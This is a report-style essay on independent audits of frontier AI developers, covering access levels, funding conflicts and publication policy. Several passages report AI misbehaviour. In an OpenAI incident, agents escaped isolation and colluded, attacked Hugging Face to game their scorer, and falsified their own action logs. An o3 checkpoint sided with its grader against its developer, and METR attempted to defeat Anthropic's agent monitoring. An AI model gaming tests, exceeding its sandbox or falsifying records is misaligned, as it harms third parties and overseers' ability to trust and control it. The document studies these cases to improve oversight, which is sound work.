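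METR has since received wider access. In March 2026 it tried to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, according to METR's list of its work. In May it published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Google DeepMind has also let outside specialists review a safety case, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026).

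In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools. Their access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

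Current practice therefore now goes beyond AAL-1. The arrangement at Anthropic offers much of the access needed for AAL-2, though the researchers still have to turn that access into findings. AAL-3 remains out of reach because it also requires full access to every model and a verified account of how the company uses its chips. Companies' reluctance may now be as big an obstacle to AAL-3 as the technology. AAL-4 depends on tamper-proof hardware checks that nobody has shown to work across a whole company, so the January judgement still holds for it.

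### Scope and contract

The investigation into OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how an audit proceeds and where it can fall short. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher investigated at OpenAI's offices. They studied one incident rather than the whole company, but they followed much the same steps as an audit.

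An audit starts with an agreed scope, which auditors should be free to widen if they find something unexpected. On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

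The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat and how training had produced the behaviour. The last omission was the most serious, since METR had argued that investigations should trace an agent's motives back to its training, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI examined part of this question itself, but the investigators didn't check its account. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the cheating, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

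Apollo wants outsiders to assess training runs directly by testing versions of a model saved along the way, examining the training data and reviewing how staff responded to warning signs, because a tendency to deceive may appear halfway through training and no longer be visible in the finished model. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on saved versions of OpenAI's o3, which Apollo had trained further for the purpose. In one scenario, a late version sided with the system that graded it, against its developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Testing only the final version wouldn't show when or why the behaviour changed.

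The contract should also say who may publish what. METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. Anthropic's later agreement with METR restricts METR less. According to UA.News, Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

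METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, and used roughly $400,000 worth in six days. That is as much as the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit. A donor who wants auditors to pay for their own computing would need to budget for it separately.

### Secure access

Auditors need to see a company's confidential information without leaking it. They can work on the company's premises or use laptops that it monitors, and the company can limit some material to a few members of the audit team. At OpenAI, the investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and the agents' messages to one another.

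At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that these were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back, and on their third visit gave them records of almost every agent that had used the main message board. This was better evidence because the agents were selected with a simple search rule, so the investigators could check how many the rule had missed. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have based their conclusions on a much less complete sample.

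The investigators couldn't query the internal model most involved in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. An AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to examine those systems.

For tests of a model, a newer technique can hide each side's secrets from the other. Normally, evaluators who test a model through an API reveal their questions to its developer, which could then train the model to answer them. If the developer instead handed over the weights, it would risk their theft. In August 2026 Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage runs, tried a "double-blind" test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model:

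1. Both sides agreed on the code that would run.
2. The hardware of a secure part of a Google computer produced evidence that it would run the agreed code.
3. Google's weights and AVERI's questions then entered that part of the computer in encrypted form.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

OpenMined, which supplied the software, confirms in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the questions or responses and AVERI couldn't see the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Google DeepMind (2026) says the method removes the need to choose between exposing questions and exposing weights.

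The pilot still required some trust in Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's own services verified the evidence from the hardware. The model also fitted on a single GPU, whereas a leading model needs many. Encryption increased the computing needed by less than 5%, according to MINT Research's description of the project's technical report. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. Donors who want to make the method routine should therefore pay for standard contracts and reusable code as well as engineering.

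### Testing and interviews

Auditors should choose their own methods and compare what staff say with what the records show. The investigators at OpenAI interviewed nine researchers in some depth. To check whether the records were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

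They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Faults in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, and these agents worked together to trick the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

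The agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out more skilful tampering, which might have left no trace.

The biggest weakness was the analysis. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. These agents missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and one invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but doubted that they would have noticed it. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system, or an open-weight model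 running on OpenAI's own premises, process the confidential transcripts.

### Corrections and reports

A company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record should include the company's objections and the auditor's replies. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish a correction from pressure. OpenAI asked for more than factual corrections, and METR says it also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR also admits that some of its wording reflected a worry that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, but readers should treat the report's tone as partly negotiated.

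The company's board and senior executives should receive the full audit report, and sometimes regulators should too. A public summary should state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and anything the auditor couldn't examine. If the company writes the summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair.

METR's private report on OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR also stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions. Such a statement is easy to include and should be standard, since readers can't judge the importance of text they can't see.

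### When findings expire

Auditors should state what would make their findings invalid. For example, a finding might apply only to one version of a model without internet access, and would no longer hold if the company gave the model a web browser. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and serious incidents should trigger extra reviews, while software monitors daily changes.

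METR's account of what happened in July doesn't go out of date in this sense, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's next model would behave the same way, and a company couldn't use it to show that the problem has gone.

### Who sets standards and trains auditors

AVERI wants outside audits to become both effective and universal. It launched in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) describes it as a think tank that runs a few pilot audits and doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. AVERI also develops tools, drafts standards and advises on policy. It was a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum and helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Brundage calls this a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one.

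AVERI's target was $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit would pay for 8 to 16 person-months of work. Eight people working for six weeks would use about 11 person-months. AVERI's figure covers the whole organisation, not only salaries, so it isn't a guide to auditors' pay.

No law or accreditation scheme defines who counts as a frontier AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The government would approve its standards, but as a nonprofit it could pay staff more than the government does. A separate scheme would train and certify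 auditors, perhaps including academics who already have many of the technical skills.

A related proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license outside organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Licensing would make auditors easier to hold to account, but it would also make the quality of audits depend more on the licensing body's skill.

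### What companies have to do

Most current commitments are voluntary or haven't taken effect:

| Measure | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits, with published summaries, of frontier developers with over $500M in annual revenue | Law; audits required from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Adequate access, information and time for qualified independent evaluators | Companies choose whether to sign |
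| California SB 813, in its 2025 form | Private bodies chosen by the state certify AI developers, which gain some protection in lawsuits | Bill |
| California AB 1405, in its 2025 form | AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct | Bill |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six AI companies work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI let outside experts work inside the company | Voluntary |

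Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audits become compulsory almost 18 months later. MINT Research describes them as compliance audits, so a company with a weak safety policy could pass by following it. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also compare the policy with best practice elsewhere.

The European code already applies to companies that have signed it, but giving evaluators access to a model isn't the same as auditing the company. The two California bills address who may act as an auditor and what a company gains from certification, which the Illinois law leaves open. California's two-year legislative session ended in 2026, and any bill that hadn't passed by then would have to start again. A donor should check what happened to both bills before paying for work that depends on them.

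The White House accord doesn't specify how companies should fund evaluators, how much access to give them or whom they should report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Companies have to settle these questions themselves, and Anthropic has done more than OpenAI so far. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will pay the firm directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

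OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell an auditor less. A contract for embedded evaluators should therefore list what employees may share and protect those who share it.

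Voluntary inspection can still develop into a stronger system. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Because it insured the boilers, it had a financial reason to find faults. Insurers might also press AI companies to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues want national governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies.

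### Inspections between laboratories

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize of $5–20 million rewards AI laboratories for inspecting one another. Engineers at a rival laboratory already know how to train a frontier model and where staff might cut corners, so they would need much less preparation than most auditors.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of outside audit in early summer 2025, when each tested the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in some OpenAI models, particularly around misuse. The companies published their criticism of each other, which is encouraging. But they did not inspect each other's security, records or decisions, and both had released newer models by the time the results appeared in late August.

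Rival companies would find it harder to arrange full inspections of each other because they have trade secrets to protect. Each would also have a reason to be lenient if it expected the other to inspect it next. A neutral body could reduce both problems by choosing the inspectors and controlling what information they take away.

At estimated prices, $5 million would pay for 8 to 16 AAL-1 audits. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, so the prize would probably do more to attract independent inspectors than to change a developer's mind. Judges should pay only for inspections that examine non-public evidence and lead to a published report, because otherwise two friendly companies could win with superficial inspections of each other.

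### Will audits become box-ticking?

Companies may learn to satisfy auditors without becoming safer. For example, if a standard requires a plan for responding to incidents, every company will write one. An auditor who only confirms that the plan exists learns almost nothing. A better auditor would examine a past incident to find out how long staff took to notice it, who could shut the system down and whether they did.

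Brundage and colleagues recognise that fixed rules encourage companies to aim for the measure instead of the result, and that standards that take years to revise fall behind models that change within months. Loose rules, however, let companies look for the most lenient auditor. The framework therefore sets fixed goals but lets auditors choose their methods and follow unexpected evidence. Auditors should keep their test questions secret and write down in advance what would count as a failure. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it.

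Some evidence suggests that an auditor can resist pressure to approve. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research and said publicly that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions, which an auditor would have missed by checking only that the survey had been done.

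METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews. A firm that depends on fees from yearly compliance audits in Illinois will have more reason to keep its clients happy. METR's review therefore shows that tough audits are possible, but not that a commercial market will provide them. Most of the proposed safeguards also depend on an oversight body that doesn't yet exist.

One of that body's jobs is to have a second team repeat some audits with the same access, and donors can pay for this now. If auditors carry out ten AAL-1 audits a year at $450,000 each, repeating two of them, chosen at random after the first team has finished, would add $900,000, or 20%. Two repeats are too few to measure the overall quality of auditing, but every auditor would know there was a one-in-five chance that another team would check their work. The companies would have to agree to this before the first audit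 began, because a company that had just received a favourable report would have little reason to let in a second team.

A donor could also test the auditors, much as researchers tested their tools on models with planted objectives. Five teams could examine the same imitation company, which would have realistic records, a working model and ten hidden faults. At the same price per team, this would cost $2.25 million plus the cost of building the imitation. If most teams found only three of the faults, companies and lawmakers would have good reason to distrust a clean report from any of them.

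## Keeping researchers and auditors independent of their funders

An auditor who finds a serious fault may hesitate to report it if doing so could mean losing money, access or friends. Researchers face the same pressure when they decide what to study and what to publish.

### Four kinds of dependence

| Dependence | What it can bias | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A company pays for work about itself | Findings, and whether unwelcome ones appear | Auditors the company pays find fewer faults than others who examine the same system |
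| A donor's wealth rises with AI companies | Topics, especially proposals to slow or limit AI | The donor rejects such proposals more often than donors without AI shares do |
| One donor provides most of a grantee's income | Topics, and any criticism of the donor | Grantees change subject whenever the donor does |
| Funders, grantees and companies share staff and friends | Who gets money, and how gently reviewers write | Ratings of the same work change when reviewers can see the names |

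Auditors can depend on a company even if it doesn't pay them. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in outside assessments voluntarily. An assessor who embarrasses a company may therefore not get access to its next model. METR didn't charge OpenAI for its investigation, but it still softened some wording for fear of discouraging future invitations.

A company that funds research may influence the questions more than the answers. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market. If economists spent all of it on careful studies of retraining, every study could be sound, but nobody would have asked whether slower releases would protect more jobs.

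A donor can give up personal profit and still depend on AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* cites a spokesperson as saying that he and Cari Tuna moved the stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. If the nonprofit keeps the shares, its budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

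By default, Coefficient Giving donates its own stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This policy goes further because that charity does no AI work. But the separation is incomplete because Coefficient has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which supports malaria charities. A large gain for the foundation could therefore free some of Coefficient's money for other causes.

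Personal ties are the hardest to remove. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the work on Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he has also written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do these reviews. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

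A reviewer who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to be polite about it, as does one who has friends there. EleutherAI's staff have seen their pay triple or quadruple when companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hired them away, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How philanthropy built, lost, and could reclaim the A.I. race*. METR's founder, Barnes, says in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with the companies for the same people.

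Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, so a long ban would exclude many qualified people. A shorter ban, combined with a rule against auditing a former employer, would probably exclude fewer of them.

### When the audited company pays

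Philanthropy and payments from AI companies together fund most assessment today. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the compulsory audits in Illinois could easily follow the same model. If a company chooses next year's auditor, every firm that wants the contract can guess that it would prefer a favourable report, even if it never asks for one. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" and compare the danger to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

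Credit ratings provide a cleaner test than the crisis does, because two agencies changed who paid them at different times. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after it started charging the companies. The timing makes payment a likely cause of the rise, though the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong.

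Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid their own pollution auditors, whose readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

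The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Checking a chimney's emissions is also easier than checking a claim that a model won't deceive its users. But random assignment and repeat audits don't depend on what is being audited, so audits of AI could use both.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives without choosing one, because they found little evidence on how well any of them works.

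| Source of money | Who could choose the auditor | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on AI companies | A regulator or independent administrator | Companies may try to control the administrator |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund's managers | A company can stop contributing after a harsh report |
| Insurers | The insurer | They may ignore losses their policies don't cover |
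| Government | A public agency | Political pressure, and pay that can't match the industry's |
| Philanthropy | The donor or the auditor | Few large donors, and no power to demand access |

A levy could be very small. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, which implies sales of about $37.5 billion. A levy of 0.1% of sales would raise $37.5 million a year from Anthropic alone, enough for about 37 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each.

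Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, but only of risks they would have to pay for. Suppose a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $500 million. A $1 million audit that halved the chance would save society an expected $50 million a year. It would save the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer wouldn't buy it. Somebody else therefore has to pay for audits of catastrophic risks, though insurers could fund checks on common, moderate losses.

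The framework presents insurers as more promising, calling them "natural principals" for auditing. Two of its listed authors work for the AI Underwriting Company. That company is also among the donors to AVERI, the institute that led the paper, according to AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. The paper lists its authors' employers, so readers can take the connection into account and still judge the argument about insurers on its merits.

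A compulsory levy with randomly assigned auditors looks best in the long run, because a company could neither choose its auditor nor withhold the fee, but it requires a law. Until there is one, philanthropy is the better source of funding for audits of catastrophic risks, and a government agency or a court-style panel could assign the auditors. Illinois would be a good place to test the idea before audits become compulsory there in 2028. A donor could pay for random assignment and repeat audits at half of the companies that agreed to take part, though there are so few frontier developers that the trial would detect only a large difference between the two groups.

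### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and leading models solved under 2% of the problems. The announcement didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper around the same time. In January 2025 a commenter on the forum LessWrong reported that Epoch had not told many of the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding or its access to the problems.

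Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, largely confirmed the account. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

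Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would hold back. It had agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. There are innocent explanations that could account for the gap, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. The problem is that outsiders had to consider cheating, because they learned who owned the test only after seeing the score.

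Withholding 50 solutions provides only a limited check, because scores on so few problems vary widely by chance. A model that truly solves a quarter of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on a set of 50. Testing on the set would reveal that a model had memorised most of the answers, but it could easily fail to show that a developer had used the problems to guide its training.

Epoch later promised to keep ownership of future tests and give AI companies equal access, which addresses the control that OpenAI bought. Contributors also need to know who is paying before they start work, because a researcher who objects to helping a particular company can't take back a problem that the company already owns. Funders can prevent this by refusing to support any test whose contract keeps the sponsor secret from the people writing the problems.

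### What the rules allow

The strictest rules cover gifts from AI company employees as well as from the companies. METR can't accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its donation page. It also takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. If METR can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose it in the reports affected. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their staff, although Transformer had named it among the likely recipients of gifts from Anthropic employees.

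AVERI accepts API credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It does accept personal donations from the developers' employees. The Decoder reports that employees contributed to AVERI's first $7.5 million, and that Brundage says such donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

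OpenAI said its £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project wouldn't affect which projects won funding. The test-maker ARC Prize takes donations from AI labs whose models it scores, and says the money doesn't influence its testing.

| Organisation | Company money | Company employees' money | Free access or credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Not for risk assessments | No | Yes |
| AVERI | No cash | Yes | Yes |
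| Astralis | No | No | Not a tester |
| Alignment Project | Yes | No published rule found | Yes, for grantees |
| ARC Prize | Yes | Some rules cover laboratory donors only | Needed for testing |

A promise that money won't affect decisions is more credible when someone else makes them. Civil servants and outside experts chose the Alignment Project's grants, so to affect them OpenAI would have had to influence people it didn't employ. ARC Prize is in a weaker position because it both receives the donations and verifies the scores. However, its tests produce numerical scores under a common policy, which leaves less room for favouritism than a written judgement about a company's safety culture.

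Anthropic's matching scheme complicates a rule like AVERI's. The company donates up to three of its own shares for every share an employee donates. If an employee gave an auditor shares worth $100,000, Anthropic could give another $300,000 worth. An auditor that refuses company cash should say whether it accepts the match and, if so, how quickly it sells the shares. While the auditor holds them, it has the financial interest that Anthropic's policy forbids reviewers to have.

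METR's rule avoids this but doesn't address other cases. A former employee may hold more shares than a current one. An employee could also give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to fund METR, which doesn't seem to count as a gift at the employee's direction. Refusing all indirect money would be impractical, but an auditor could ask each large donor what share of their wealth is in companies the auditor examines, and publish the answers as ranges.

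### Money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. It had already put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. The lowest and highest prices since then come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the last column is each price multiplied by the number of shares.

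| Date | Share price | Value of the fund's shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $70.3 billion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $62.5 billion |
| 3 December, record | $122.18 | $103.5 billion |

The fund gained about $41 billion in eight days without receiving any new shares. It may soon receive more, because Anthropic's board may add 2% of the company each time the value rises 50% above a baseline. The first such threshold is reportedly $124.50 a share. If the price reached it and the board added the shares, the fund would grow from about $105 billion to nearly $148 billion.

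Employees may give sooner than the fund does. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme, Canelakes reports, and TechCrunch estimated their pledges at $23 billion, with another $53 billion from the company's match at $95 a share. According to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, interviews suggest that much of this money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction now and choose charities later, with no deadline for paying out.

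The 80% of their shares that the founders promised to give away was worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares, although Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold over $280 million worth to the underwriters just after the listing.

None of the gifts announced so far pays for technical safety research or audits. Canelakes lists $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and the $200 million for work on the labour market. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, and Canelakes counts that gift as policy spending.

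Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charitable foundation, which would have to pay out a minimum each year and file public tax returns. In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says this arrangement leaves decisions with Anthropic and makes openness voluntary. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. If the fund pays for audits, Anthropic should give the money to an outside body that chooses the auditors, because otherwise it would be paying for its own inspection through a subsidiary.

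### Does scrutiny depend on share prices?

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. Coefficient funds much of the work of Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI. On this view, a fall in AI shares would leave fewer people to watch the companies.

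If a funder has $10 billion, 60% of it in AI shares, and those shares fall by 80%, its $6 billion of AI shares becomes $1.2 billion. With the other $4 billion unchanged, it has $5.2 billion left, or 52% of what it had.

If the funder spends a tenth of its assets each year, its grants drop from $1 billion to $520 million. If it had already promised $400 million for the coming year, the money left for new grants and renewals would fall from $600 million to $120 million, a cut of 80%. A laboratory due for renewal that year could lose its entire grant, while one with two years left might be unaffected.

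But a funder doesn't have to tie its budget to the share price. The same funder could keep spending $1 billion a year for about five years, and would have good reason to do so if it expected dangerous systems within three years. It could also sell shares before a fall. If only 20% of its assets were in AI, the same crash would leave it with 84% of its wealth.

Stan's argument therefore applies best to funders that hold their AI shares and spend a fixed percentage of what they own. It applies least to scrutiny that the law requires or taxpayers fund, such as the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had £66 million a year according to Brundage and colleagues. Gifts of real shares are also safer than the FTX money was. A crash would shrink future donations, but a court would be unlikely to make charities return past ones.

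Auditors funded by an AI company's shareholders could hesitate to criticise the company in case its share price falls and their funding falls with it, though this effect is probably small. Suppose an auditor gets $20 million a year from holders of Anthropic shares, and its report lowers the share price by 10%. It would lose $2 million if the donors cut their gifts in proportion, but $10 million if a donor who provides half the money took offence and stopped giving. Limits on how much any one donor may give would therefore protect the auditor better than rules about shares.

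### Who sets the field's agenda

Some critics think the deeper problem is that a few donors have shaped what counts as AI safety. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people influenced by effective altruism and related ideas built a community whose institutions reinforce one another. Newcomers learn which problems matter from the same network that later judges their proposals. The study explains how a consensus could persist without good evidence, but it can't show whether the consensus is wrong.

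Newer criticism is about which groups don't get funded. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer doubts that much Anthropic money will reach groups that want to halt AI development, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for that institute, with money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. This counts against the strongest version of the charge, since a stake in an AI company evidently doesn't stop every donor from supporting its opponents. Coefficient may also reject a protest group because it doubts that protests work. Outsiders could judge between these explanations if Coefficient published its reasons for rejecting well-known applicants, with their consent.

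In politics, narrow funding can backfire even when the donors mean well. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft federal bill that would have strengthened rules on frontier AI but overridden many state laws. A leading safety advocacy group ran advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. Leicht liked the bill but accepts that the group's strategy was reasonable. He objects that politicians who cared about safety and wanted such a bargain had almost no organised support, and that new donors will find few groups to fund except those already committed to one strategy.

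One defence of concentrated giving is that foundations can support unpopular work, or work on problems that are decades away, because they answer to neither voters nor customers. *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary* (McKey, 2025) attributes this argument to the political scientist Rob Reich. AI safety in 2015 was a good example, since few governments or companies would have paid for it. The defence is weaker now that the field has money, because a donor's freedom to fund unpopular work helps only if different donors make different choices.

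Berger says there is "a great deal of room" for other organisations and doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. Coefficient also told Transformer that it increasingly advises donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. That brings in more money, but if the new donors follow Coefficient's advice, its staff will decide where more of the field's funding goes. A new donor who wants to widen the field could start with good applicants that Coefficient has turned down, and pay reviewers from outside Coefficient's network to choose among them.

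## Weighing open publication against restricted access

Independent research and audits are useful mainly because other people can learn from them. But once a tool or test is public, anyone can use it, including people who want to do harm and companies that could train a model to get past it. Nobody can reliably withdraw it, so researchers and funders have to decide before release who should have access to which materials.

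### From full publication to secrecy

| Form of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can download the paper, code, data or weights | The NNsight library |
| Delayed release | The same, after a wait | OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, whose larger versions it held back in 2019 |
| Managed access | Vetted users work under conditions | A collection of biology papers that researchers must apply to use |
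| On-site use | Visitors examine material on the owner's premises | METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI |
| Secrecy | Nothing | A company's unpublished safety tests |

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a form of managed access in which people use an AI system on the developer's servers without getting a copy. The developer has to limit how people use the system and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around those limits. Both are much easier when the system runs on the developer's computers than when it runs on the user's.

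A project can release its parts in different ways, because each part helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a new insight mostly helps skilled attackers who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. A team could therefore publish its paper and restrict the weights.

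### The case for openness

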